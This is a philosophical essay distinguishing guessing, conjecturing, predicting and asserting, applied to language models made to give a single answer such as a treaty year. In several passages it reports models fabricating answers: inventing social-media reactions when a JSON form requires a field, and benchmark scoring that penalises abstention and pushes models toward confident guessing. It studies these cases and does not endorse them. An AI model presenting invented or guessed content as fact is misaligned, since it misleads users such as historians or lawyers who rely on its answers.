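# Guessing and Asserting When an AI System Must Pick an Answer

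## Asserting, guessing and being made to answer

Philosophers of language distinguish guessing from asserting. Both are speech acts, things a speaker does by uttering words. A speaker can use the same words for either, but needs far better grounds to assert than to guess. The distinction is useful in practice with language models, the AI systems that answer questions in text, because users and developers often give them no way to decline. A model that has to answer will do so whether or not it has grounds, and the reader has to work out whether the answer is a guess or an assertion.

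Suppose a historian asks a model what year two states signed an obscure treaty, and tells it to give one year. The model assigns a probability of 0.40 to 1921, 0.30 to 1922, 0.20 to 1923 and 0.10 to 1924. It replies "1921".

The reply "1921" could be an assertion or a guess, and the word alone doesn't show which. Philosophers call this a difference in force. The content of an utterance is what its words express in context, here that the treaty dates from 1921. Its force is what the speaker does with that content, such as asserting it, guessing it or asking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the examples "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut", which share a content but differ in force. Grammar doesn't determine force either. "You'll be more punctual in the future" is an ordinary indicative sentence, but it may be a prediction, an order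 or a threat. The reply can be an assertion even though "1921" is only a fragment of a sentence. The same encyclopedia's *Assertion* reports the philosopher Robert Stainton's argument that people can assert things with fragments, for instance by saying "very fast" while looking at a car.

### What an assertion requires

To assert something is to say that it is so and to present oneself as standing behind it, open to the challenge "How do you know?" Standing behind it matters because, although many philosophers have said that an asserter presents a proposition as true, a guesser in some sense does that too.

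Much of the recent debate concerns what a speaker needs before asserting something. Timothy Williamson gave the question its usual form: one must assert p only if p has C, where C is a property still to be filled in. Williamson's own answer is the knowledge norm, which says that one must assert only what one knows. Its defenders appeal to the way people talk. "How do you know?" is a fair response to an assertion, which would be strange if asserters did not have to know. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds self-defeating. And a person who has not heard the result of a lottery should not tell a ticket holder "Your ticket did not win", however many tickets there are. The lottery case suggests that a high probability is not enough. In the treaty example, raising the model's probability for "1921" from 0.40 to 0.99 would make the answer much safer, but it would not obviously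 entitle the model to assert it.

The rivals fill in C differently:

- The truth norm permits a speaker to assert only what is true, so a lucky "1921" would pass.
- The justification norm asks for proper justification, whether or not the claim turns out to be true.
- The belief norm asks only that speakers believe what they assert.
- The certainty norm asks for more than knowledge: the speaker's evidence must give the highest degree of justification.
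- Context-sensitive norms let the standard move with the situation, so that "There is no cheese in this curry" may be fine to say to a friend who mildly dislikes cheese and wrong to say to one with a deadly allergy.

Defenders of the justification norm reply that it explains the lottery case and the self-defeating sentence equally well. They also point to cases where the knowledge norm seems too strict. For example, someone might read the time from a café clock and correctly say that it is 4.35, unaware that the clock had stopped days earlier at that same time. This person doesn't know the time, because they are right by accident, but few people would fault them for answering.

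Experiments on ordinary speakers have not settled whether proper assertion requires truth. In studies reviewed in the encyclopedia's entry on assertion, John Turri asked participants whether Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, should tell a guest that she has one. Most said no, which favours norms that require truth. When later researchers changed the question, for example to whether Maria was permitted to say it, most participants accepted false but well-supported assertions. Marsili and Wiegmann traced the conflict to the word "should", which Turri's participants had apparently read as asking what would serve Maria's purposes. The entry concludes that the latest studies favour norms without a truth requirement, but that more research is needed.

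The dispute matters less for the treaty than one might expect. The knowledge and certainty norms rule out asserting "1921" at a probability of 0.40, and the justification norm presumably does too, since the model gives 0.60 to the date being something else. The truth norm allows the assertion only if the date is correct, which the archives would have to settle. The belief norm allows it only if leaning towards an answer counts as believing it. But on Williamson's picture, as Gaszczyk stresses in *Norms of Speech Acts*, a speaker who breaks the norm has still made an assertion, just as a player who cheats is still playing the game. The model's lack of knowledge therefore does not by itself make "1921" a guess, and the answer may instead be a bad assertion.

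### Guesses, conjectures, estimates and credences

A guess is an answer the speaker offers as a pick, without claiming to know it. A conjecture is a claim offered as having some support, but not enough to assert it. Asserting commits the speaker to more than conjecturing does, and conjecturing to more than guessing. An estimate is a value given for a quantity and judged by how close it comes. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, follows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in distinguishing estimates from guesses, for which closeness does not count. If the states signed in 1922, "1921" is as wrong a guess as "1850", but as an estimate it is off by a year, which may be good enough.

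The philosopher Rachel McKinnon sees no good reason to divide acts such as guessing, asserting and guaranteeing into separate kinds, and defends a norm of assertion loose enough to cover them all. Gaszczyk notes that most accounts treat guesses as separate from assertions. Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, uses "guess" more broadly than it is used above, for any all-or-nothing answer to a question that allows only such answers. In this sense, people can guess things they know. For example, a person asked to choose between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "an apple is a fruit" picks the apple without hesitation, and Horowitz still counts the pick as a guess. She concedes that readers may find this usage partly stipulative.

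The four numbers in the treaty example are credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. The model's credences obey the laws of probability. They add up to 1, so its credence in any other year is 0. Its credence that the treaty dates from 1921 or 1922 is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, and its credence that the treaty does not date from 1921 is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Joyce calls it a useful fiction that a person's confidence is always this precise.

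A model's credence in an answer is the probability that its behaviour or internal state assigns to that answer. One rough way to estimate it is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. A model that answers "1921" in about 40 of 100 independent runs is behaving as if its credence in that answer were 0.40. Researchers can also study how confidence affects what a model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for declining to answer (abstaining). It used the results to calculate an indifference point, the level of confidence at which a model is as likely to abstain as to answer. Researchers can measure confidence in this sense and relate it to behaviour without first deciding whether a model has beliefs as people do.

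### How an answer can be forced

The historian's model divided its credence among four possible years and gave one because the historian asked for one. An answer is forced when declining is forbidden, unavailable or penalised as heavily as an error. This can happen in several ways, some of which the reader never sees.

MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two standard multiple-choice exams for language models, have no "I don't know" option, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. The prompt can restrict the model further. One used in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reads "Answer with the letter of the correct option only." A model that follows it cannot add a caveat or decline to answer. The options may also be poor. If the historian had offered only 1930 and 1931, the model would have had to name a year in which it had no confidence.

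An instruction can force an answer without giving a list of options. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example "make your best guess if unsure". This is the most candid way to force an answer, because the person who wrote the instruction knows they are asking for a guess. "Give one year" also forces an answer, but it is less candid because it leaves open whether the questioner wants a guess or assumes that the model can answer without guessing.

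A user who insists on yes or no also forces an answer, which can be surprising. The model says 1921 when the historian asks for a year. Had the historian asked "Was it 1921, yes or no?", the model's better answer would have been "No", because its credence that the treaty dates from some other year is 0.60. The model's credences are the same in both cases, but the questions offer different alternatives. Someone who took both answers as assertions would think that the model had contradicted itself.

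Software often forces a model to answer even when no person insists on it. Programs that use language models commonly require the answer in JSON, a format with named fields, some of which may be compulsory. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what happens when a model has nothing to report. Thirteen models received social-media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and had to describe how people were reacting. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when it answered in free prose, and in all 40 when the form had a required field for sentiment. A historian's catalogue entry with a compulsory four-digit year would force an answer in a similar way, but the model would have some inclination towards a particular year, whereas any answer in Usman's test was a fabrication.

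Not every model fills in the form it is given. In all 40 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote an explanation in prose instead. Developers can prevent this by restricting the model at each step to text that the form permits. When Usman did this to five smaller models, with no field value that meant "insufficient evidence", they fabricated answers in 98 to 100% of trials.

The remaining kind of forcing happens before anyone asks a question. Most popular tests of language models mark "I don't know" as an error, so a model that doesn't know an answer can gain points only by guessing. Developers use these scores when they choose training data and methods, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this pushes models towards guessing in general. A model trained this way may guess even when a question leaves it free to decline. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports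 a real case similar to the treaty example, in which a widely used chatbot was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

Not every forced answer is a guess. A model told to give one year for the end of the First World War will answer 1918, as it would have without the instruction.

### Acting on "1921"

The historian wants to use the date the model gave, and may reasonably treat the question as answered if the model asserted it. The encyclopedia's entry on assertion describes the philosopher Robert Brandom's account, in which an asserter takes on a duty to defend the claim and authorises the hearer to claim whatever follows from it. On that account, the historian could print 1921 in a caption, conclude that the treaty came before a conference held in early 1922, and refer doubters back to the model.

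If "1921" was a guess, the historian has no such permission. The year is a good place to start looking, but the conclusion about the conference is no better supported than the year. According to the model's own credences, the treaty probably dates from after 1921. If those credences are well calibrated, a historian who copies a hundred such answers into a catalogue will enter about sixty wrong dates.

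The wording of an answer gives little warning that it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedging phrase such as "probably" or "I think". Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64.0%, but 40.2% of unhedged answers were also wrong.

How much this matters depends on how the answer is used. A historian who relies on a wrong guess to choose which box of papers to open first wastes an afternoon, but a lawyer who relies on one to count a deadline from the date of signature could lose the case.

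## What a speaker owes for an assertion, a conjecture and a guess

If a historian doubts a model's answer of "1921" and asks for support, how much the model should be able to give depends on whether it asserted, conjectured or guessed the date. The entry on speech acts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks these acts by how much a speaker must be able to say when challenged, with assertion requiring the most and guessing the least.

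### Three challenges to "1921"

The simplest challenge, "You're wrong", applies to all three acts. If the states signed in 1922, "1921" is false whether the model asserted, conjectured or guessed it. The acts share the same standard of correctness but differ in the obligations the speaker takes on.

The challenge "How do you know?" applies only to assertions. A model that asserted "1921" has to answer it, perhaps by naming the volume of a treaty series that prints the text, or else retract or weaken the claim. With a credence of 0.40, the model probably has no adequate answer. Gaszczyk's survey, *Norms of Speech Acts*, describes Caponetto's distinction between retracting a speech act, which cancels the commitment, and amending it, which changes the commitment's strength. The model could amend its assertion to a conjecture: "I can't show that it was 1921, but that year fits what I have."

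If the model had conjectured the date in the first place, "How do you know?" would have been the wrong question, since a conjecturer doesn't claim to know. "Why 1921?" would still have been fair, because a conjecturer must give some reason, such as that the two foreign ministers met that year. A guesser can reply "No reason, you asked for one year" without doing anything wrong. The encyclopedia places the educated guess somewhere between conjecture and guess. An example might be an answer from a model that has information that these two states signed most of their treaties in the early 1920s, but has none about this treaty.

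These tests show what a speaker owes, which may be less than the speaker could offer. A guesser, for example, can have excellent reasons but no duty to give them.

The acts also differ in what a speaker can add without undercutting them. Speakers undercut an assertion by admitting that they don't know it to be true. Simion (2022), in *The epistemic normativity of conjecture*, finds the same oddity in the weaker act of conjecturing, since a doctor can't comfortably conjecture that a patient has flu and add that there is no reason to believe it. But people can say that they have no confidence at all in a claim and still offer it as their guess, as Benton and Turri (2013) point out in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*.

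Gaszczyk also uses lying as a test. People can lie by asserting, but on this view a conjecture commits the speaker to too little to count as a lie, even when the speaker doesn't believe it. If the model favoured 1922 but answered "1921", the answer could be a lie if it was an assertion, but as a conjecture it would only be insincere, which is a lesser fault. The same presumably goes for a guess.

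### Guessing as a disclaimer

Two older accounts explain why a guesser owes so little. Horowitz reports that L. Jonathan Cohen (1974) thought people sometimes say they are guessing to signal that they don't stand behind a claim and to give up responsibility for it. Gendin (1998) described a guesser as someone who weakly endorses a claim while considering the evidence too weak for knowledge. On both accounts, a speaker who says "1921, but that's a guess" is making a disclaimer, about responsibility on Cohen's account and about evidence on Gendin's.

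A speaker may decline responsibility for a claim that the evidence supports well. A quiz contestant who is sure of an answer, for example, may say "I'll guess 1918" out of modesty or caution. This case fits Cohen's view that a guesser's state of mind may be anything from suspicion to certainty, but it doesn't fit Gendin's description. Ernest Sosa, whose account Horowitz also reports, treats a guess as an attempt at the truth that the guesser does not endorse on reflection, and he allows that some guesses amount to knowledge. Philosophers in the 1980s argued over an example of this kind, the exam candidate who reliably gives right answers without realising it.

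Cohen went further and called guessing "a substitute for proper reasoning", something that can't itself be justified. Horowitz disagrees, because people talk of good and educated guesses and would criticise a candidate who chose the option that her evidence supported less. She also cites Roy Sorensen's remark that "Your guess is as good as mine" is not a tautology, as it would be if no guess could be better than another. Horowitz seems right. If a model with the credences in the treaty example answered "1924", it would have guessed badly, even though it owed nobody a reason. But her argument doesn't refute Cohen's point about responsibility, because a person can decline to defend a choice and still have chosen poorly.

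### Ranking the acts by the belief they express

Another tradition ranks the acts by the speaker's state of mind. In 1985, John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken proposed defining every kind of force by seven features, two of which concern strength. One is the strength of the act's aim. Insisting, for example, is a stronger attempt than requesting to get someone to do something. The other is the strength of the mental state the act expresses. Imploring, for example, expresses a stronger desire than requesting does. Simion shows how one might extend this to conjecture. Assertion would express full belief, and conjecture something between full belief and suspended judgement, such as a credence above 0.5 or the belief that the claim is probable. Guessing would rank lower still.

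The weakest acts on the scale are a problem for Searle's account. He held that assertives, the family of acts that includes assertion, express belief and commit the speaker to the truth of what they say. But he conceded, in a remark that Benton and Turri quote, that the degree of belief and commitment "may approach or even reach zero". Critics reply that a condition is empty if someone with no belief at all can meet it. Scientists routinely propose and investigate hypotheses that they neither believe nor vouch for. The critics conclude that hypothesising, conjecturing and guessing don't belong to the assertive family.

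This objection works better against some of these acts than others. Simion distinguishes conjecturing from putting forward a hypothesis, which people do to see what would follow from it and which may need no evidence. But if someone conjectures that she will teach epistemology next year and turns out to have had no reason to think so, she can expect the reply "Why would you say that?" So if conjecture is a separate act, the example of scientists and their hypotheses shows little about it.

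Guessing is harder to place. Someone who says "Suppose it was 1921; then the treaty came before the conference" need not be expressing a belief, and neither need someone who guesses "1921". But if the treaty dates from 1922, the guesser was wrong and the person supposing was not. Whether a guess counts as an assertive therefore depends on whether assertives are defined by being open to error or by expressing belief. The ordering by challenges doesn't require an answer to that question. It is also more practical, because the historian can ask the model for a reason but cannot observe how strongly, or whether, it believes anything.

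### Predicting a date that is already fixed

Prediction resembles guessing but requires more of the speaker. Benton and Turri argue that a prediction need not be about the future, although most people say that this is what makes something a prediction. When everyone knows that a game is over but not who won, it still makes sense to ask "Whom do you predict won?" Cosmologists say that their theories predict a very hot early universe. A prediction can also come true without the speaker learning of it, so the common view can't be saved by saying that predictions about the past are really about what the speaker will learn. If Edwin Hubble had predicted on his deathbed that astronomers would become eligible for the Nobel Prize in physics, the prediction would have come true even though he didn't live to hear of it. A model can therefore predict the year of a treaty signed a century ago.

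By Benton and Turri's definition, one may predict something if and only if one properly expects it. To expect something, in their sense, is to regard it as more likely than not, and the expectation is proper when the evidence makes the thing more likely than not. They place four acts on a scale according to what each requires and how much credit a speaker earns for being right. The last column applies the scale to the treaty.

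| Act | What the speaker needs | Credit if right | "1921" at a credence of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | No evidence or credence | None | Permitted |
| Predict | Evidence that makes the claim more likely than not | Partial | Not permitted |
| Assert | Knowledge | Full | Not permitted |
| Guarantee | Knowledge that one knows | Full, with a bonus | Not permitted |

"I have no idea, but I'm going to guess 1921" sounds fine. It sounds a little worse with "predict" in place of "guess", and Benton and Turri suspect this is because a prediction needs at least a slight leaning or reason, and a guess doesn't. "I predict 1921, but I don't expect it" also sounds off, though it isn't contradictory. On their account, the speaker admits to not really expecting what they predict, and so gives up some of the credit a straightforward prediction could have earned.

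Their rule has an awkward exception. Before a basketball tournament with more than sixty teams, fans "predict" a winner although nobody gives any team a better than even chance. Benton and Turri suggest that when everyone understands this, the most likely option stands in for a proper expectation, but they add that it is then unclear whether the fans are predicting or guessing. The historian's four candidate years create the same situation with fewer options.

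Cariani, in *On Predicting*, agrees that norms define prediction and that a prediction need not be about the future. For Cariani, the discovery of the answer must lie in the future. A historian about to open the archive could therefore ask for a prediction of the year, but a historian who had already read the treaty could not make one. Cariani also holds that predicting is sometimes asserting and sometimes not, which seems sensible. If someone asks "Who do you think will win?" during a close election, the answer "Obama will win" is plainly a prediction, and "How do you know?" would be a strange response. The same words could be an assertion in another setting. Philosophers who count all predictions as assertions, such as Matthew Weiner, usually hold that assertion requires only truth. Gaszczyk concludes that much of the dispute is about how widely to apply the word "assertion".

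In a talk announced by the University of Maryland, Paolo Santorio argues that to guess is to choose among several salient options, and that one may predict something only when no alternative is salient. On this account, the model could not properly predict 1921 while 1922 was a salient alternative, even with a credence of 0.90 in 1921. Benton and Turri would allow the prediction at any credence above 0.50. When a model must choose from a list, the list makes the alternatives salient, so on Santorio's account its answer looks like a guess however confident the model is.

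### Simion's case that conjecture demands more than assertion

Almost everyone who has written on conjecture takes it to be less demanding than assertion. Timothy Williamson says that its evidential norms are more relaxed, and John Turri puts it lower on what he calls a credibility index, which ranks speech acts by how much credibility the speaker stakes on them. Simion argues that this view is at best half right.

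She grants the half that concerns quantity. Conjecturing that the treaty dates from 1921 takes less evidence for 1921 than asserting it does. But support can also differ in kind, and the kind that conjecture needs may be harder to get. Her main argument starts from a definition by Kent Bach and Robert Harnish. To conjecture a claim, on their account, is to express the belief that there is reason, but not sufficient reason, to believe it, and to intend the hearer to believe the same. To assert a claim is to express belief in it and to intend the hearer to believe it. Her argument then goes as follows:

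1. Let p be "The treaty dates from 1921" and let q be "There is reason, but not sufficient reason, to believe p."
2. By the two definitions, someone who conjectures p does exactly what someone who asserts q does. Conjecturing p is therefore one way of asserting q.
3. A kind of act inherits the norms of the wider kind to which it belongs. If dancers had to wear light shoes, so would people dancing a waltz.
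4. If one must assert only what one knows, then one must conjecture p only if one knows q.

Simion restricts the rule to the speaker's own position, so that speakers may conjecture p only if they know that they have some warrant, but not enough, to believe p. Without this restriction, if a colleague on the other side of the world had just found conclusive evidence for p, q would be false and nobody could know it. A speaker who had not heard the news would then break the rule by conjecturing p. By "some warrant" Simion means evidence that favours p over its negation by a fair margin.

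This is why Simion thinks conjecture is the more sophisticated act. Someone can assert that it is raining just by knowing that it is, but to conjecture it they need a view of their own evidence and where it falls short. Small children can't do that, which Simion regards as a merit of her account. She stays neutral on whether guessing works the same way, since studies suggest that even preschool children have the concept of a guess. Under her rule, a model conjecturing 1921 would have to not only give that answer the highest credence but also know roughly how good its support for it is.

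The rule also sets an upper limit, so a speaker with enough evidence to believe a claim may not conjecture it. A doctor who conjectures that a patient has flu and mentions having conclusive evidence does sound strange. Benton and Turri can explain this without an upper limit. They hold that anyone in a position to make a stronger claim is also in a position to make a weaker one, but that speakers should normally make the strongest claim their evidence permits. Simion considers a similar explanation and objects that it doesn't apply to all speech acts alike. People complain "Why didn't you tell me you knew?" when someone merely conjectures what they know, but nobody complains when someone asserts what they could have guaranteed. This difference is real, but it may only show that hearers often need to know whether the speaker knows and rarely need a guarantee.

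Now suppose that the historian's list contains ten years. The model gives 1921 a credence of 0.28 and each of the other nine 0.08. The year 1921 is three and a half times as likely as any other year on the list, but the model's credence that it is wrong is 0.72. Under the encyclopedia's test, the model may conjecture 1921 as long as it can give some reason. Benton and Turri, who suggest that a conjecture may require no more than suspicion, could probably agree that the model may do so, but Simion says it may not.

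Simion defends this answer with the example of a detective who has seven suspects, a butler with a 0.4 probability of being guilty and the victim's six sons at 0.1 each. Simion agrees that the detective may conjecture that the butler did it, but says that this permission is practical, because the detective has a job to do and cannot suspend judgement. Her evidence still makes it 0.6 likely that the butler is innocent. Simion compares the case to a coin rigged to have only a 0.4 chance of landing heads. If anything, she argues, one should conjecture that it won't land heads.

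The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the coin has only two outcomes and heads is the less likely one, whereas the butler is the most likely of seven. Simion's verdict gets better support from her view of what a speaker conveys by conjecturing. If "I conjecture that it was the butler" conveys that the evidence favours his guilt over his innocence, the detective has conveyed something false, but not if it conveys only that there is some reason to suspect him. Ordinary usage probably allows both readings. But a historian who hears "My conjecture is 1921" could well take the date to be more likely than not, so a careful speaker whose confidence is 0.28 or 0.40 would call the answer a guess.

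Gaszczyk objects to Simion on different grounds, arguing that conjectures can't be assertions because they fail tests that every assertion passes. For example, people don't lie by conjecturing. Simion could answer that they can lie about their evidence. Someone who conjectures 1921 while knowing that every document points to 1922 has arguably lied about q, if not about p. A more serious weakness is that the fourth step of Simion's argument depends on the knowledge norm. Readers who think that assertion requires only justification should conclude that a conjecturer needs only a justified view of her own evidence, which is much easier to have than knowledge of it. Simion also gives arguments that don't rely on Bach and Harnish's definitions. The main one is that people keep up the practice of conjecturing because it lets hearers learn how strong the speaker's evidence is. This account of what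 conjecture is for is plausible, but it is also compatible with a weaker rule.

### If belief and assertion are guesses too

All these rankings assume that believing and asserting must meet a high standard and guessing only a low one. Some philosophers now deny this. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, argues that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand, and that there are strong reasons to identify thinking with believing. On this view, it can be rational to believe something with arbitrarily low credence. There is some linguistic evidence for this. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, point out that people happily say "I don't know if it'll rain, but I think it will", or that they think a lottery ticket will lose. Asked where a student will go to law school, they can sensibly say "I think he'll go to Yale" when Yale's chance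 is 38% and no other school's is higher. By the same standard, a model that gives 1921 a credence of 0.40 can say that it thinks the treaty dates from 1921.

Dorst and Mandelkern extend the idea from thought to conversation. They propose that speakers should say their best guess, rather than only what they are certain of. People often say things like "It'll be Biden or Bernie" during a primary election. If Jim says this, nobody takes him to be certain, yet a listener would report that he said it would be one of the two, not merely that he guessed so. These remarks also follow the pattern of guesses. A speaker who thinks Yale is more likely than Harvard may say "He'll end up at Yale" but not "He'll end up at Harvard". In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) also argue that people should assert what they believe and that both belief and assertion are weak. On that view, the model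 could properly assert "1921" at a credence of 0.40, which every norm that requires knowledge or certainty forbids.

Opponents have replied about both belief and assertion. *Strong belief is ordinary* accepts that the English word "believe" often picks out a weak attitude, but argues that a strong notion of belief is just as much a part of common sense. Planning also suggests that we use a strong notion. If a historian intends to see the original treaty and believes she can do so only by visiting Geneva, consistency requires her to intend to visit Geneva, which it wouldn't if this were merely her best guess. Defenders of strong norms of assertion still point to the challenge "How do you know?" Doubters answer that the challenge only asks for reasons, since nobody goes on to say "Yes, but how do you know?" once a speaker has given excellent ones. That answer has some force against the knowledge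 norm, but it is a much weaker defense of an assertion made at 0.40 confidence, because the speaker would have no excellent reasons to give.

If Holguín, Dorst and Mandelkern are right, the flat sentence "The treaty dates from 1921" would not show that the speaker claims to know the date, and a historian could not treat the absence of "I guess" as a sign of knowledge. Much of the old distinction between guessing and asserting would remain, however. Dorst and Mandelkern are open to calling the broad class of such remarks "sayings" and keeping "assertion" for a special kind that requires certainty. Fewer remarks would then count as assertions, and speakers would have to do more to show that they are making one.

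The duties behind the challenges would also remain, because a rule about when someone may speak does not settle what they owe afterwards. A lawyer counting a deadline from the date of the treaty needs whoever gave the date to answer "How do you know?" or withdraw it, whether philosophers call that person's act an assertion, a strong assertion or a guarantee.

Dorst and Mandelkern also distinguish having a best guess from stating one, and the distinction matters when someone forces the answer. If an attacker threatens to punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you should name a number, say 457, though you have hardly any idea. The number you give under pressure need not be what you think. Likewise, a model told to give one year may answer "1921" when its best guess would otherwise have been "1921 or 1922".

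## Deciding whether a model's forced answer is a guess

In discussing the treaty example, we have assumed that a language model can assert, conjecture and guess. Several philosophers deny that today's models can assert anything. If they are right, "1921" isn't an assertion, so it can't be a bad one. It could still be a guess, since guessing commits a speaker to less than asserting does and may also require less of the speaker.

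### Can a system that can't assert still guess?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can make assertions only if it meets two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they exist to tell people how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pre-trained to predict text fails the first requirement because its outputs need only be probable. Models trained further for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that they fail the second because nobody can sanction them.

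Sanctioning a speaker takes more than complaining, as Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*. On this account, hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. People can track its credibility and it responds to them, but it still asserts nothing because a bad reputation does it no harm. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current models are conscious or care about anything, so the same reasoning applies to them.

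The descriptive-function requirement also applies to guessing, because a guess is an attempt at a true answer. The sanction requirement is harder to apply. An asserter risks credibility, which hearers can withdraw, but a guesser risks very little. Guessing does have standards, and a quiz team may stop consulting a member who always picks the least likely option. But the team can do that without holding anything against the person, much as people stop reading a bad thermometer. So Butlin and Viebahn's argument probably allows a well-trained model to guess even though it can't assert. Someone who thinks every speech act needs a speaker with something to lose would disagree.

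Williams and Bayne take a middle position on whether chatbots assert. They find real reasons to say that chatbots do. People keep using chatbots because the answers are often informative, and chatbots defend, explain and retract what they said. The same falsehood worries people in a factual answer but not in a story a user requested, which suggests that chatbots perform different acts in the two cases. On the other side, critics doubt that chatbots understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what their listeners think, or stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

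Williams and Bayne respond by comparing chatbots to toddlers. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" is doing something like asserting, but has only a partial grasp of the words and of the practice. They call this proto-assertion and argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with different strengths and weaknesses. They cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activity made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is at least somewhat like having beliefs. Other philosophers, such as Green and Michel, doubt that anything can be only partly a speech act.

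If speech acts come in degrees, a model should be closer to full guessing than to full asserting. On Paul Grice's account, an asserter intends the hearer to form a belief, partly by recognising that intention. A guesser needn't want anyone to believe the guess, so a poor understanding of other minds is less of an obstacle to guessing than to asserting. But guessing requires understanding the words as much as asserting does, because nobody can guess that a treaty dates from 1921 without some idea of what a treaty is.

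In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues on moral grounds that models can't assert. He uses "assertion" to mean speech whose role is to pass on knowledge by giving one's word. He argues that this requires the ability to cooperate, and that cooperation requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight and to act accordingly. People who receive such respect in a joint project owe it in return. Someone who walks away while another person is talking owes them an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it none. Almotahari concludes that models have no discursive respect for us and so can't assert, though they may still pass on knowledge as a reliable clock or an animal signal does.

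The browser tab example isn't enough to support this argument. Almotahari suggests that we owe models no respect because disrespect can't harm them. A critic could accept that and still hold that a model gives weight to a user's goals, since a model could be disposed to help someone who can't harm it.

The argument doesn't apply to guessing, because guessing isn't a way of giving one's word and doesn't require cooperation. A contestant who wants only the prize money and doesn't care whether the host learns anything can still guess. But Almotahari also uses his conclusion to question whether models know what words mean. If they don't, they can't guess either.

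Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, rules out guessing. He points out that most theories of meaning require a speaker to have communicative intentions, follow conventions or stand in the right causal relations to the things spoken of. Chatbots don't meet these conditions, so on his view their outputs are literally meaningless. He thinks users aren't deluded, because they are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks. They can learn about the world from this game, much as people can learn where Crotone is by picturing Italy as a boot and finding the town on its arch.

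Williams and Bayne object that this account leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Even if Mallory is right, the historian still has to decide whether the character in the game is vouching for 1921 or only picking it, because that affects what she can safely enter in her catalogue.

People can also assert things by means of a model, whether or not the model can assert anything itself. Green and Michel describe a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines that the department implicitly endorses. Likewise, if a museum lets a model fill in the dates in its catalogue and publishes them under its own name, the museum has asserted those dates, even if the model only guessed them, and a visitor can fairly ask the museum how it knows. Williams and Bayne note that in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, usually no person or organisation endorses each sentence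 in this way.

### What makes an answer a guess

Suppose a model can guess, even if only partially or in make-believe. Whether its answer is a guess or an assertion might then depend on the setting in which it had to pick, the speaker's state of mind, or the commitment openly expressed in the answer.

Horowitz defines a guess as a forced choice of a proposition, made with the aim of choosing a true one. The choice may be purely mental, and guessers may be certain or may think they are probably wrong. If someone has to choose between "The moon is made of green cheese" and "The next seven cars I see will all be green Toyotas", the second is the sensible guess, although it is almost certainly false. Horowitz needs this broad definition because she wants to measure the accuracy of credences by the guesses they support. She therefore sets aside ordinary conversation, including cases where people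 avoid the most likely answer to keep a birthday surprise. The historian, however, is having a conversation and wants to know what she may do with the answer.

A definition based on the speaker's state fits the everyday thought that people guess when they don't know. But a state of mind has several parts, and a speaker can have some without the others. Colin Radford's 1966 paper "Knowledge — by Examples" started the debate about an exam candidate who is reliably right without realising it. He would say he is guessing, although he is as accurate as someone who knows the subject.

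A model could be in a similar position. Suppose its training data included the treaty's text and it correctly answers "1921" in 98 of 100 runs, but it gives its confidence as "about 40%" when the historian asks. Its answers suggest knowledge of the date, but its stated confidence suggests a guess.

On Sosa's account, both descriptions can be right, since he counts some guesses as knowledge. A model's knowing the date therefore wouldn't prove that it had asserted the date, or even that it hadn't guessed.

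The third criterion is what the answer presents to the reader. An answer that invites "How do you know?" is an assertion, and one that presents only a pick is a guess. This depends on the wording and on anything else that both the model and the reader can see, including the question. The table applies the three criteria to five answers. Under the speaker's state criterion, an answer counts as a guess when the model doesn't know that the answer is right.

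| Answer | Setting | Speaker's state | Displayed commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare letter on a multiple-choice test | Guess | Varies from item to item | Guess |
| "1921", after "give your best guess" | Guess | Guess | Guess |
| "No", after "Was it 1921, yes or no?" | Guess | Guess | Depends on what the questioner wants |
| "1918" for the end of the First World War, after "give one year" | Guess | Not a guess | Assertion |
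| A flat "1921" in ordinary chat | Not a guess | Guess | Assertion |

If we judge an answer by the commitment it displays, a bare letter counts as a guess because of how exams work. An examiner marks "C" right or wrong without asking the candidate how she knows. The letter looks the same whether she knows the answer or has no idea.

Some researchers infer a model's answer from its probabilities, without having it write one. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute, then compared the probabilities each model gave to "A" and "B" as the next piece of text. Most of the models gave these two options almost all the probability, but a pre-trained-only version of Mistral 7B gave them a combined probability of 0.0004, so Bladon and Bent flag its results as unreliable. A preference for "A" over "B" in such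 a model is hardly a guess, because the model would almost never have given either answer.

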